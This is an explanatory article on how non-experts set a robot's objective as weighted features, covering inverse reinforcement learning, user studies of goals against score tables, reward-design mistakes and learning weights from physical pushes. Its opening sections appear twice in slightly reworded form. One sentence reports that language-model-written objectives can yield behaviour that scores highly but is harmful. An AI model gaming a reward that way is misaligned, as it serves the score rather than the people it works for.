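# How non-expert users set a robot's objective, and how wrong feature weights end up in its behaviour

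## What is a robot's objective, and how can a person without training set it?

Engineers usually give a robot that plans its own movements a rule that scores every possible movement, and its planning software searches for the one with the highest score. This rule is the robot's objective, also called a reward function. For a robot that welds the same joint all day, an engineer can write the objective once. But a robot that works beside people in a kitchen or an office has to suit those people, and two of them may want the same job done differently. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let non-expert users, people without training in robotics or machine learning, set or repair the objective.

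Several of these researchers have used the same scene, in which a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a seated person and a laptop. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017), people corrected an arm that tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table or took it over the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) still opens with an arm that keeps its coffee upright and passes uncomfortably close to a laptop. People can see what is wrong with such a motion without any training, but it is harder to put the complaint into a form that a planner can use.

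### From features to a score

A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that a person may care about. Take three for the coffee scene: how upright the cup is, how far it is from the laptop, and how close it is to the table. A trajectory, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the path the robot follows through time. Each feature has a value at every step of that path, and adding up the values gives the feature count, Φ(ξ), which is one total per feature. A weight is the number that sets how much, and in which direction, a feature counts. With a weight of zero the feature makes no difference to the score, and a negative weight on distance from the laptop would draw the cup towards it. If θ (theta) stands for the list of weights, the objective is

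R(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + θ₃Φ₃(ξ)

The score is the sum of the totals, each multiplied by its weight. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) used this form in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, together with a penalty for the effort a person spends on pushing. Their robot arm planned a new highest-scoring trajectory whenever its weights changed. In the 2017 experiment, Bajcsy and colleagues treated the same sum as a cost to minimise, which changes only the signs.

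Suppose a path has ten steps and each feature ranges from 0 to 1 at each step, so each feature's total ranges from 0 to 10. Here are two candidate trajectories with invented totals.

| Trajectory | Cup upright | Distance from laptop | Closeness to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Around the laptop | 8 | 7 | 5 |

With weights of 1 for uprightness, 0.2 for distance from the laptop and 0.5 for closeness to the table, the path over the laptop scores 9 + 0.4 + 4 = 13.4 and the path around it scores 8 + 1.4 + 2.5 = 11.9, so the robot carries the coffee over the keyboard. Raising only the laptop weight, to 1, changes the scores to 15 and 17.5, and the arm goes around. The robot's choice switches at a laptop weight of 0.5, so a change from 0.45 to 0.55 reverses it, even though a larger change from 0.1 to 0.4 makes no visible difference.

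The weights also trade off against each other. If the laptop weight stays at 1 and the table weight rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the path over the laptop wins by 23 to 22.5. A person who asked only for a lower cup would see it pass over the laptop again. Doubling all three weights doesn't change which path wins, because both scores double. The person therefore has to get the ratios between the weights right, and I doubt that many people could state theirs for cup tilt against laptop distance.

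## What is a robot's objective, and how can a person without training set it?

A robot that plans its own movements needs a way to rank them. Engineers usually give it a rule that scores every possible movement, and its planning software searches for the one with the highest score. This rule is the robot's objective, also called a reward function. An engineer can write the objective once for a machine that welds the same joint all day. But a robot that works beside people in a kitchen or an office has to suit those people, who may want the same job done differently. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let non-expert users, people without training in robotics or machine learning, set or correct the objective.

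Several of these researchers have used the same scene, in which a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a seated person and a laptop. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017), people corrected an arm that tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table or took it over the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) still opens with an arm that keeps its coffee upright but passes uncomfortably close to a laptop. People can see what is wrong with such a motion without training, but it is harder for them to express the problem in a form that a planner can use.

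### From features to a score

A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that a person may care about. Take three for the coffee scene: how upright the cup is, how far it is from the laptop, and how close it is to the table. A trajectory, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the path the robot follows through time. Each feature has a value at every step of that path, and adding up the values gives the feature count, Φ(ξ), which is one total per feature. A weight is the number that sets how much, and in which direction, a feature counts. With a weight of zero the feature makes no difference to the score, and a negative weight on distance from the laptop would draw the cup towards it. If θ (theta) stands for the list of weights, the objective is

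R(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + θ₃Φ₃(ξ)

A trajectory's score is the sum of its feature totals, each multiplied by its weight. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) used this form, together with a penalty for the effort a person puts into pushing the robot arm. The arm planned a new highest-scoring trajectory whenever its weights changed. In the 2017 experiment, Bajcsy and colleagues minimised the same sum instead of maximising it, which flips the signs and changes nothing else.

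Suppose a path has ten steps and each feature ranges from 0 to 1 at each step, so its total ranges from 0 to 10. Here are two candidate trajectories, with invented totals.

| Trajectory | Cup upright | Distance from laptop | Closeness to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Around the laptop | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Suppose the weights are 1 for uprightness, 0.2 for distance from the laptop and 0.5 for closeness to the table. The path over the laptop scores 9 + 0.4 + 4 = 13.4 and the path around it scores 8 + 1.4 + 2.5 = 11.9, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. Raising only the laptop weight, to 1, changes the scores to 15 and 17.5, and the robot goes around. The two paths tie at a laptop weight of exactly 0.5, so an increase from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the robot's path, but a larger increase from 0.1 to 0.4 does not.

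The weights also trade off against each other. If the laptop weight stays at 1 and the table weight rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the path over the laptop wins by 23 to 22.5. A person who asked only for a lower cup would see it pass over the laptop again, even though the laptop weight hadn't changed. Doubling all three weights doesn't change which path wins, because both scores double. So the person has to get the ratios between the weights right, and probably few people could state their ratio for cup tilt against laptop distance. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) makes the same point about driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how a driver trades one aim against another.

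A robot's objective can take forms other than a weighted sum. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) describes deep-learning methods that skip the feature list and work from the robot's full description of its surroundings, but they need far more data from people. With a short list of weights, a person can point to the number that is wrong.

### What the robot receives from a person

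A user can supply weights, or evidence about them, in at least six ways:

- When a person writes scores, the robot receives the weights themselves, or points for particular facts and actions.
- When a person states a goal, the robot receives a list of facts that should hold at the end, such as "the cup is on the table".
- When a person demonstrates, the robot receives a whole trajectory, often because the person has moved the arm through it by hand.
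- When a person pushes the arm in mid-task, the robot receives a displacement at one moment, which its software spreads along the planned path to estimate the trajectory the person would have preferred.
- When a person compares two motions, the robot receives a single choice of one trajectory over the other.
- When a person speaks, the robot receives a sentence, which its software has to translate into the trajectories that fit it.

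Users can write scores directly by setting the weights themselves. In Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, participants tuned four weights for an arm (distance from a person's head, from the torso, from a vase and from the table), then ran a simulation to see what the arm would do. Specifying goals is less work for the user. *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ayalew, 2025) describes one interface in which the user specifies goals, possible actions and the relevant attributes of the room, and another in which the user gives only the goals and the software fills in the rest. But in the coffee scene, both trajectories in the table above end with the cup in the right place, so a robot given only that goal has no reason to go round the laptop.

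Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one scheme covers all these channels except, in their account, plain goals. It treats every input as a choice from a set of options, each corresponding to one or more trajectories. A comparison has two options, both known. If the person prefers the path around the laptop, the robot learns only that five times the laptop weight is at least the uprightness weight plus three times the table weight. A demonstration can carry more information because its options are all the paths the person could have shown. But the robot's designers have to guess what that set was, and a bad guess leads to bad inferences. The options also matter when the robot interprets speech. As Jeon and colleagues observe, a robot that never moves has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still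 would have asked for that, so the robot can infer that the person probably wants it to move.

The people who have tried these channels vary in background. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) recruited 30 people online for the main studies in *Goals vs. Rewards*, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course, and participants did about as well with scores as with goals. Losey and colleagues studied pushes first with ten members of the Berkeley university community, all with technical backgrounds, and then with twelve people, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds. None of Losey's participants had used the robot arm before, but they may not represent the general public.

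### Inferring weights from imperfect behaviour

Demonstrations and pushes contain no weights, so the robot has to infer what the person wanted from what they did. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from an objective and looks for behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

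It has no unique answer. An objective with every weight at zero makes all trajectories tie for best, and so it fits any demonstration whatever. Early methods therefore added a rule for picking one objective out of the many that fit. There is also the awkward fact that people do not behave optimally, least of all when they are steering a jointed arm by hand. The standard model of an imperfect person deals with this by assuming that better trajectories are more likely, with the odds growing exponentially in the score:

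P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(β θ·Φ(ξ))

The left side is the probability that a person with weights θ produces the trajectory ξ. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the actual probability is the right side divided by its sum over all available trajectories. The rationality coefficient, β, represents how closely the robot assumes the person's input follows their intended weights. Researchers call a person who fits the formula "noisily rational". Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a close relative of this model as the most popular formulation in the field.

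In the coffee example with a laptop weight of 1, the path around the laptop scores 17.5 and the other path scores 15. If these are the only two paths, the model predicts at β = 0.1 that the person will show the better one 56% of the time, little better than chance. At β = 2, it predicts 99.3%, and as β grows without limit, the probability approaches 100%. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person settles for a choice within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a lower β.

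The choice of β also governs how much the robot concludes from a lapse. Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, a laptop weight of 1 and a laptop weight of 0.2, and starts with even odds. A tired user then carries the cup over the laptop. With β = 0.1 the robot moves to 55% in favour of the lower weight. With β = 2 it moves to 99%, on the strength of one careless demonstration. (These values of β make sense only for weights on this scale, since doubling β has the same effect in the formula as doubling every weight.)

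### What alignment means for such a robot

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines value alignment as requiring a robot's actions to contribute to maximising value for the people around it, which fits even a dispute over a coffee cup fairly well. The robot should do this without adopting people's desires, since a robot that copied their morning desire for coffee would try to get coffee for itself. In the paper's proposal, the robot's aim is always to do well by the person's objective, but it starts out uncertain what that objective is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also think that watching an expert is often a poor way to find out, because someone who makes coffee efficiently will never show the robot where the spare supplies are, whereas a good teacher would.

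For the arm, alignment concerns two lists of numbers. The intended weights would express what the person wants, and the learned weights are the robot's current estimate of them. Regret is how much worse the robot's behaviour scores, by the intended weights, than the best behaviour available. If the intended laptop weight is 1 and the learned one is 0.2, the arm goes over the laptop and the regret is 17.5 − 15 = 2.5. A learned weight of 0.6 is still wrong, but the arm goes round the laptop, so the regret between these two paths is zero.

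A person's intended weights are hard to measure because they can't be observed directly. Losey and colleagues chose the weights themselves, showed each participant the resulting motion, and asked the participant to get the robot arm to follow it. Their regret figures therefore measure how well people convey a preference that an experimenter has assigned. It is a separate question whether people have such definite preferences in their own kitchens. Several people also often share a kitchen, and Jeon and colleagues regard how to combine several people's preferences ethically as an open problem.

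### A wrong weight, a missing feature, an underspecified feature

The simplest fault is a wrong weight, which can be fixed by changing the number. The robot measures the right thing but gives it the wrong importance, perhaps because a designer set a poor initial weight, or because a push meant to lower the cup also tilted it and changed the uprightness weight.

A missing feature is something the person cares about that no feature in the robot's list represents, and no choice of weights can make up for it. The three-feature list above, for example, covers tilt, laptop and table but not the person sitting at the table. A trajectory that brings hot coffee close to that person's face therefore scores the same as one that keeps it at arm's length, if their totals for the three features are equal. Bobu and Peng consider it impossible to list every feature in advance. They also distinguish a missing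 feature from one that the robot has learned poorly, for which the right remedy is more data on that feature.

An underspecified feature is in the list, but the person's input contains too little information to fix its weight. Merker and colleagues make this precise by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + β₃θ₃Φ₃(ξ))

Let the second feature be distance from the laptop. A user who concentrates on keeping the cup upright may pass the laptop at all sorts of distances. One explanation is that the laptop does not matter to the user, so that θ₂ is close to zero. Another is that it matters a great deal but the user had no attention to spare, so that β₂ is close to zero. Only the product of the two numbers appears in the formula, and it is close to zero either way. When β₂ is zero, every possible value of θ₂ fits the demonstrations equally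 well. The robot still has to plan with some value, and Merker and colleagues note that current methods read inconsistent behaviour as a sign of low weight, which turns the user's divided attention into a wrong weight. The cure is more evidence about that feature in particular. (Rani and colleagues use "underspecified" in another sense, for an objective under which several behaviours tie for best.)

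These faults are hard to tell apart by watching the robot, because a cup that passes too close to something looks the same whatever the cause. The robot can't easily tell either. Bobu and Peng point out that when its features cannot explain a push, the robot may be missing a feature or the person may have pushed clumsily, and that this ambiguity is more common with inexperienced users.

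## How well do non-experts do when they write the objective themselves?

The most direct way to get the coffee arm to go round the laptop is to write down what it should aim for. Rani and colleagues asked people to do this in two formats, a list of goals and a table of scores. In their main study, participants got 18% of the goals and 47% of the score tables right.

The study used three simulated tasks: a robot carrying a suitcase through a small workspace, a robot stacking blocks on a table, and a self-driving car picking up and dropping off a passenger while keeping its battery charged. Each task had six or seven facts that could be true or false, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, including one that ended the task. Participants watched a video and then wrote an objective that would make the robot behave the same way. They wrote goals as lists of facts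 about the final state, and scores in a table that paired facts with actions. For example, an entry of 50 for "the robot is holding the suitcase" paired with "exit the task" gives the robot 50 points for exiting while holding the suitcase. The researchers checked each goal against the correct list of facts. They ran each score table through a planning algorithm and counted it as correct if the robot did what the video showed.

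### Goals against scores

Fifteen people did all three tasks in both formats, which gave 45 goals and 45 score tables. Rani and colleagues then ran two follow-ups with changed materials.

| Study | Objectives in each format | Correct goals | Correct score tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study: 15 people, three tasks | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also show facts becoming false: 5 people, three tasks | 15 | 73% | 67% |
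| Scores for facts alone, without actions: 15 people, suitcase task only | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The researchers had expected goals to be easier. But people who watched a robot pick up a suitcase, carry it and put it down often listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" among the goals, although it was no longer true at the end. No robot can finish with the suitcase both in its grip and on the floor, so the goal was unachievable. These participants were describing the steps of the task. The same habit does less harm in a score table, because the robot can collect points for holding the suitcase on the way. About three quarters of the wrong goals contained facts that didn't belong, and hardly any merely left something out. (The paper prints 0.027% for omissions, which is probably one wrong goal in 37, or 2.7%.)

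When Rani and colleagues added animations that showed which facts had stopped being true, people got 73% of the goals right, a slightly higher share than for the scores. In the other follow-up, they removed the actions from the score table, and people got ten out of 15 right in both formats. The researchers conclude that actions had helped people to write scores. That seems to conflict with their figures, since people got more score tables right without actions than with them, though the suitcase task may have been the easiest of the three.

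Participants preferred goals. In the main study, they rated the mental demand of writing a goal at 9.4 out of 20, compared with 12.7 for a score table. They took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 to write a score table. Thirteen of the 15 found goals easier. They also rated their performance higher with goals, at 14.2 compared with 10.2 (a high number seems to mean success here), even though they made more mistakes with goals.

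### Saying too little and saying too much

Rani and colleagues call an objective underspecified if it lets another behaviour tie with the wanted one. They call it overspecified if it allows no such tie but a shorter objective would also have prevented ties. They measure length by counting the facts in a goal or the non-zero entries in a score table.

The coffee arm's objective can be underspecified or overspecified. With weights of 1 for uprightness and 0.5 each for laptop distance and closeness to the table, the path over the laptop and the path around it both score 14, so the objective is underspecified and the arm may take either. Raising the laptop weight to 1 makes the path around win. But that path would also win, by 7 to 2, with the laptop weight alone, so by this definition the full list of three weights is overspecified. Someone who wants to avoid spills would still keep the uprightness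 weight. The definition covers only one behaviour in one layout, and a weight that makes no difference there may matter when the cup starts somewhere else.

In the main study, 36% of the score tables were overspecified and only 9% underspecified, although the researchers had expected people to say too little more often than too much. The comparison somewhat favours scores, because the researchers counted underspecified score tables as correct but goals that left out a necessary fact as wrong. Counting the four underspecified tables as wrong lowers the share of correct score tables from 47% to 38%, which is still about twice the share of correct goals.

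Scores can also describe behaviour that goals can't. A planner that has only a goal takes the shortest route to it, so no goal will produce an avoidable detour. Rani and colleagues prove that some score table makes the detour optimal. Their proof uses a table of zeros, which gives every route the same score, so it shows very little about whether a person could write a useful table.

### How far "equally capable" goes

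Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts are "equally capable" of using goals and scores. Once the videos made the facts clearer, there was no sign of a difference in accuracy between the two, but people still got between a quarter and a third of the objectives wrong. Ten correct answers out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to 85%. In the five-person follow-up, each person wrote three objectives, which probably resemble one another. The table of statistical tests covers workload and time but not the accuracy of the written objectives, and in samples this small, finding no difference is weak evidence that people do equally well with both.

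The participants weren't all novices, either. Five of the 15 in the main study had taken an AI course, and three described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks were simple enough for people to keep every fact in mind, and that no action had an unexpected result. A score table can also be correct with many different sets of numbers, whereas the coffee arm needs the right ratios between its weights. This study doesn't test whether people can supply those ratios.

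People did much better when they only had to read an objective. A separate group of 15 saw a correct objective and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They chose correctly for 93% of the goals and 91% of the score tables, compared with 33% expected from guessing. This task is easier than writing an objective, and the researchers had written the objectives. A user whose own table contains a mistake has to imagine what the robot will do, unless the interface shows it, as the simulation in Ratner and colleagues' study did.

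### Trained people make similar mistakes

People trained in AI have this problem too. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people from four American research universities an hour to train an agent in a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. All of them had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research, and 17 were PhD students. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at every step it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Its task was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants set the points the agent received per step in each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

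A simple answer was available: one point for every step without hunger and zero otherwise. Yet 97% of participants added points or penalties for something else. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted objectives still led to the intended behaviour. With the food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did. (Rani and colleagues' 47% for score tables is a coincidence, and the tasks are too different to compare.)

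One participant chose −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives the agent half a point per step for not being thirsty, even when it is hungry. In that participant's grid, the walk from water to food took between three and nine steps. An agent finishes a three-step walk without becoming thirsty 73% of the time, but a nine-step walk only 39%. When the walk is nine steps, the agent gets more reward by staying at the water and going hungry.

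Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and their comments help to explain these mistakes. Of the 30 participants, 83% ranked the conditions from best to worst and assigned points to match, while only 30% mentioned that points add up over time. The agent maximises its total, so a mediocre condition that it can maintain for 200 steps may earn more points than a good one that takes many steps to reach. The coffee arm's feature counts are also totals, so if its paths can vary in length, a positive weight on uprightness rewards it for taking longer than necessary while holding the cup level.

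Many participants also overfitted, meaning that they tuned an objective to one learning set-up and made it worse for others. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as overfitting if any objective the participant had tried and dropped did clearly better than the final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several objectives and whose final one worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. This criterion is easy to meet, since a single dropped objective doing better under a single algorithm is enough, but some of the differences were huge. With one algorithm, agents trained on an objective that a participant had dropped spent 138,092 steps without hunger, against 1,031 for the one the participant submitted. In a separate experiment with 5,196 objectives, the researchers found almost no relation between an objective's rank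 under one setting of the learning software and its rank under another. This should be less of a problem for a robot arm whose planner reliably finds the highest-scoring path.

Trial and error is nevertheless the normal method. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had used it for their latest objective. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues were able to learn about the design process behind eight publications, and the researchers reported using trial and error in all eight. Language models are now used to write, test and revise objectives in the same way. A small rating exercise in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found that objectives written this way can produce behaviour that scores highly but is unnatural or even harmful.

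Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners with a master's degree or doctorate to tune eight weights for a simulated lunar lander so that they agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of video clips. Five practitioners saw only the totals that their weights gave to each clip. The other six also saw an agreement score. For example, weights that ranked 12 of 15 pairs as the expert did and three the other way would score (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Landers trained on the finished objectives reached the pad in 20% of test runs without the agreement score and in 63% with it. This difference rests on very few people. The average of 0.20 without the score has a standard error of 0.20, which is what one complete success and four complete failures would give. Participants changed their weights about 50 times without the score and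 44 times with it, which is a lot to ask of an everyday user.

### A wrong picture of the robot

People choose an objective by imagining what the robot will do with it. If they imagine the wrong behaviour, they can know exactly what they want and still write an objective that produces something else. Mechergui and Sreedharan call this expectation mismatch and define it formally in *Expectation Alignment* (2024). They made a similar argument about goals in *Goal Alignment* (2023).

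They start with two models of the same task. The robot's model, Dᴿ, contains the situations it can be in (its states), its actions and what each action leads to. The person's model, Dᴴ, contains what the person believes about all this. The person also has a set of expectations, each of which limits how often the robot should be in certain states. "Never over the laptop", for example, sets the frequency of the states in which the cup is above the laptop to zero. Finally, a planning function, Pᴴ, gives the behaviours that the person thinks the robot might choose for a given objective. With these pieces, Mechergui and Sreedharan define two terms:

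- An objective is human-sufficient if every behaviour that the person thinks the robot might choose meets all the expectations in the person's model.
- A human-sufficient objective is misspecified if at least one behaviour that is optimal in the robot's model breaks an expectation there.

Suppose a user believes that the laptop's open screen blocks the arm, so it has to go around. The user therefore sets the laptop weight to zero, the uprightness weight to 1 and the table weight to 0.5. In the user's model, this objective makes the arm carry the cup around the laptop, so it is human-sufficient. But the robot's model also includes the path over the screen, which scores 13, compared with 10.5 for going around.

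A laptop weight of 1 would have worked in both models, but Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no objective works. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has mixed them up. Every objective that looks right to the supervisor makes the robot press the wrong switch. This happens because the paper's formal set-up gives points only for actions taken in a state, and the robot takes no action in the end state, so the supervisor can only reward the press itself. If reaching the safe state earned points, the robot would press whichever switch leads there. This is a good reason to reward outcomes instead of movements wherever a robot can measure the outcomes.

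The planning function also accounts for the mistakes in the two earlier studies. Rani and colleagues' participants had watched the suitcase being put down, and Booth and colleagues' participants knew how the agent ate and drank. But many of them misunderstood how the software would use a list of facts or a set of points.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also propose a way for the robot to check the objective with the person. The robot's software uses the written objective and the person's model of the task to work out which states the person might want it to avoid or visit. If the robot can't respect all of these, it asks about the ones in conflict, for example whether it needs to avoid the space above the laptop. In simulated grid worlds, the average number of questions ranged from about one to 14, and the robot broke no expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats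 a written objective as evidence about the intended one, broke between about one and six on average. No people took part, and the program took its answers from the known solution. The method also needs the person's model of the task in advance, which a robot in somebody's kitchen would first have to learn.

### From aims to outcomes to weights

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) proposes a procedure that would let non-experts build an objective without writing any numbers themselves. The person lists their aims, then keeps asking why each one matters until the answers are things that matter in themselves. In the paper's driving example, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time" and "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost". Each of these then needs at least one measurable outcome, such as trip duration in seconds. Some of the measures are rough. Shi and Knox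 suggest using peak acceleration to measure collisions, but a car that brakes hard to miss a cyclist would also score badly on it. For the coffee arm, asking why the cup should stay upright might lead the user to mention the risk of spilling hot coffee on the person at the table, whom the three-feature list leaves out.

This produces more outcomes than the objective needs, so the next step picks a cheap subset with the help of a causal graph, a diagram of which outcomes influence which. Each outcome has a cost, for instance the difficulty of measuring it. The procedure counts an outcome as covered if it is in the subset or if all its direct causes are covered. Say that damage to the laptop depends on how much coffee spills and how near the cup is, and that spilling depends on tilt and jerky motion. With invented costs of 10 for measuring damage, 6 for spillage, 2 for jerkiness and 1 each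 for tilt and nearness, there are three ways to cover the damage:

- damage itself, at a cost of 10
- spillage and nearness, at a cost of 7
- tilt, jerkiness and nearness, at a cost of 4

Shi and Knox show that a standard network-flow algorithm always finds the minimum-cost subset. But a subset that covers the damage may still describe it badly. Tilt is dangerous to the laptop mainly when the cup is near it, and a weighted sum of tilt and nearness can't represent that unless someone adds a feature for the combination.

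The last step sets the weights by asking the person to choose between made-up outcomes. If the person prefers outcome A to outcome B, the weights must satisfy θ·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0, which rules out part of the range of possible weights. Suppose a user prefers one extra point of laptop distance to one extra point of uprightness, but prefers two extra points of uprightness to one of distance. The laptop weight then lies between one and two times the uprightness weight, and the next question can split that range. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of weights, R is the size of the starting range and ε is the error the designer will accept. For three weights, a range of 1 and an error of 0.01, this is about 25 (with logarithms to base 2) times an unspecified constant. Reducing the error to 0.001 raises the 25 to about 35. Learning weights from comparisons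 showed some promise with Muslimani and colleagues' lander, which reached the pad in 70% of test runs using weights fitted to 148 of the expert's choices.

Shi and Knox guarantee that their procedure finds the minimum-cost subset, asks a bounded number of questions and produces weights that agree with every answer. The guarantees assume that a weighted sum can express what the person wants, that someone can supply the causal graph, and that the person answers every question correctly. The paper reports no experiments with users or in simulation. The assumption about correct answers looks the most fragile, because the procedure never asks a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. If the intended laptop weight is 1.5 times the uprightness weight and the user answers the first question incorrectly, the estimated ratio will never rise above 1, even if every later answer is correct.

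## How can one push change a weight the person did not mean to change?

When a person pushes the coffee arm down towards the table, the robot's software works out the feature weights from the push. But an arm with seven joints, like the one in the Berkeley experiments, can move in several ways at once, so a downward push may also tip the cup. If the software treats the whole movement as intended, it changes the weight on the cup's height and also lowers the weight on keeping the cup upright. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning.

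Under impedance control, the most common way of handling contact between people and robot arms, the arm behaves as if springs held it to its planned path. A person can push it aside, but it doesn't learn from the push and returns when they let go, so someone who wants a lower cup has to hold the arm down for the rest of the task. Bajcsy and colleagues started from the fact that the planned path is the best one under the robot's current weights. If someone bothers to push the arm off that path, the weights are probably wrong, and the push is evidence of how they are wrong.

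### From a push to new weights

The software first estimates the path that the person wanted by spreading the push along the planned path:

ξᴴ = ξᴿ + μA⁻¹U

Here ξᴿ is the path the robot had planned and ξᴴ is the estimate of the path the person wanted. U is the force of the push, which is zero at every moment except the present one, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A links each point of the path to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly while its two ends stay fixed. Without A, the push would move only one point of the path.

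The next step connects this path to the weights. Bajcsy and colleagues use the noisily rational model, in which people tend to choose high-scoring paths, and add a penalty for effort:

P(ξᴴ | ξᴿ, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξᴴ) − λ‖ξᴴ − ξᴿ‖²)

The last term, the squared distance between the two paths multiplied by a constant λ, represents the assumption that people don't push further than they need to. To get a probability, the software would have to sum this expression over every path the person might have wanted, which takes too long while the arm is moving. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore approximate the sum around the planned path. The resulting expression depends on the weights only through θ·ΔΦ, where ΔΦ = Φ(ξᴴ) − Φ(ξᴿ) is the difference between the feature counts of the two paths.

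The software also assumes that the intended weights are probably close to the robot's starting weights, θ₀, with a bell curve of variance α around them. After one push, the best estimate is the θ that maximises

θ·ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2α)

The first part rewards weights that favour the person's path over the robot's, and the second part holds the weights near their starting values. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔΦ = (θ − θ₀)/α. Later pushes add their own differences in the same way, so the rule for every push is

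new θ = old θ + α(Φ(ξᴴ) − Φ(ξᴿ))

Each weight moves by α times the change in its feature. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights and continues the task. Losey and colleagues call this update all-at-once learning, because every feature that changed gets a new weight.

The rule sets no limit on how far repeated pushes can move a weight. Five identical pushes move it five times as far as one, even if the first was enough to show what the person wanted. The software also applies the rule at every timestep during a push, so it treats one long push as many separate pieces of evidence. And α is the same for all the weights, including those that were correct from the start.

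### A lower cup and an accidental tilt

Suppose each feature count runs from 0 to 1 and α = 1. The arm starts with a weight of 0.80 on uprightness and 0.20 on closeness to the table, and it carries the cup too high. The user pushes it down. This raises closeness to the table by 0.30, as the user intended, but also lowers uprightness by 0.12. If the user repeats the push, the weights change as follows.

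| | Uprightness weight | Table weight |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After one push | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| After four pushes | 0.32 | 1.40 |
| After five pushes | 0.20 | 1.70 |

(In practice the robot would replan after each push, so no two pushes would change the features by exactly the same amounts.)

The planner now chooses between two paths. The first keeps the cup nearly level, with feature values of 0.95 for uprightness and 0.60 for closeness to the table. The second is a little lower but tilts the cup, with values of 0.55 and 0.70. At the start, the level path scores 0.88 and the tilted path 0.58, and the level path still scores higher after three pushes. After the fourth, the tilted path scores higher, by about 1.16 to 1.14. If the uprightness weight had stayed at 0.80, the level path would have scored higher even after the fifth push. The user therefore sees nothing wrong for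 three pushes, while the uprightness weight falls by almost half, and the arm starts to tip the coffee after the fourth.

To bring the uprightness weight back from 0.20 to 0.80, the user has to turn the cup towards level, against the arm's resistance, until the changes in uprightness add up to 0.60. If each correction changes uprightness by 0.12, the user needs five more corrections to restore a weight that was correct at the start. If each correction also lifts the cup a little, the table weight begins to fall and the user may have to push down again.

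A weight learned from a push also affects the robot's behaviour beyond the place where the person pushed. Losey and colleagues count this as an advantage of learning weights, because a robot pushed closer to one table will also move closer to a second table later in the task. In their simulated laptop task, a robot that learned from pushes kept to the desired path on its own after four corrections, while a robot that only bent its path in the direction of each push needed more. But an accidental change to a weight also affects parts of the task that the user never touched.

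### Changing one weight at a time

The Berkeley and Rice University researchers proposed a remedy in a paper that Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in March 2018 (*Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave*). They assume that the person means to change only one feature at any moment, and the software has to work out which one.

The full method would calculate how changing each weight would change the feature counts of the best path, then find the weight whose pattern of changes best matched the push. This is too slow for a moving arm, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly changes the count of its own feature. The calculation then reduces to finding the feature whose count changed most, in either direction, and updating only that feature's weight.

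The push above changes the table feature by 0.30 and uprightness by only 0.12. The table weight rises to 0.50 and the uprightness weight stays at 0.80. After five pushes, the weights are 1.70 and 0.80, and the cup stays level.

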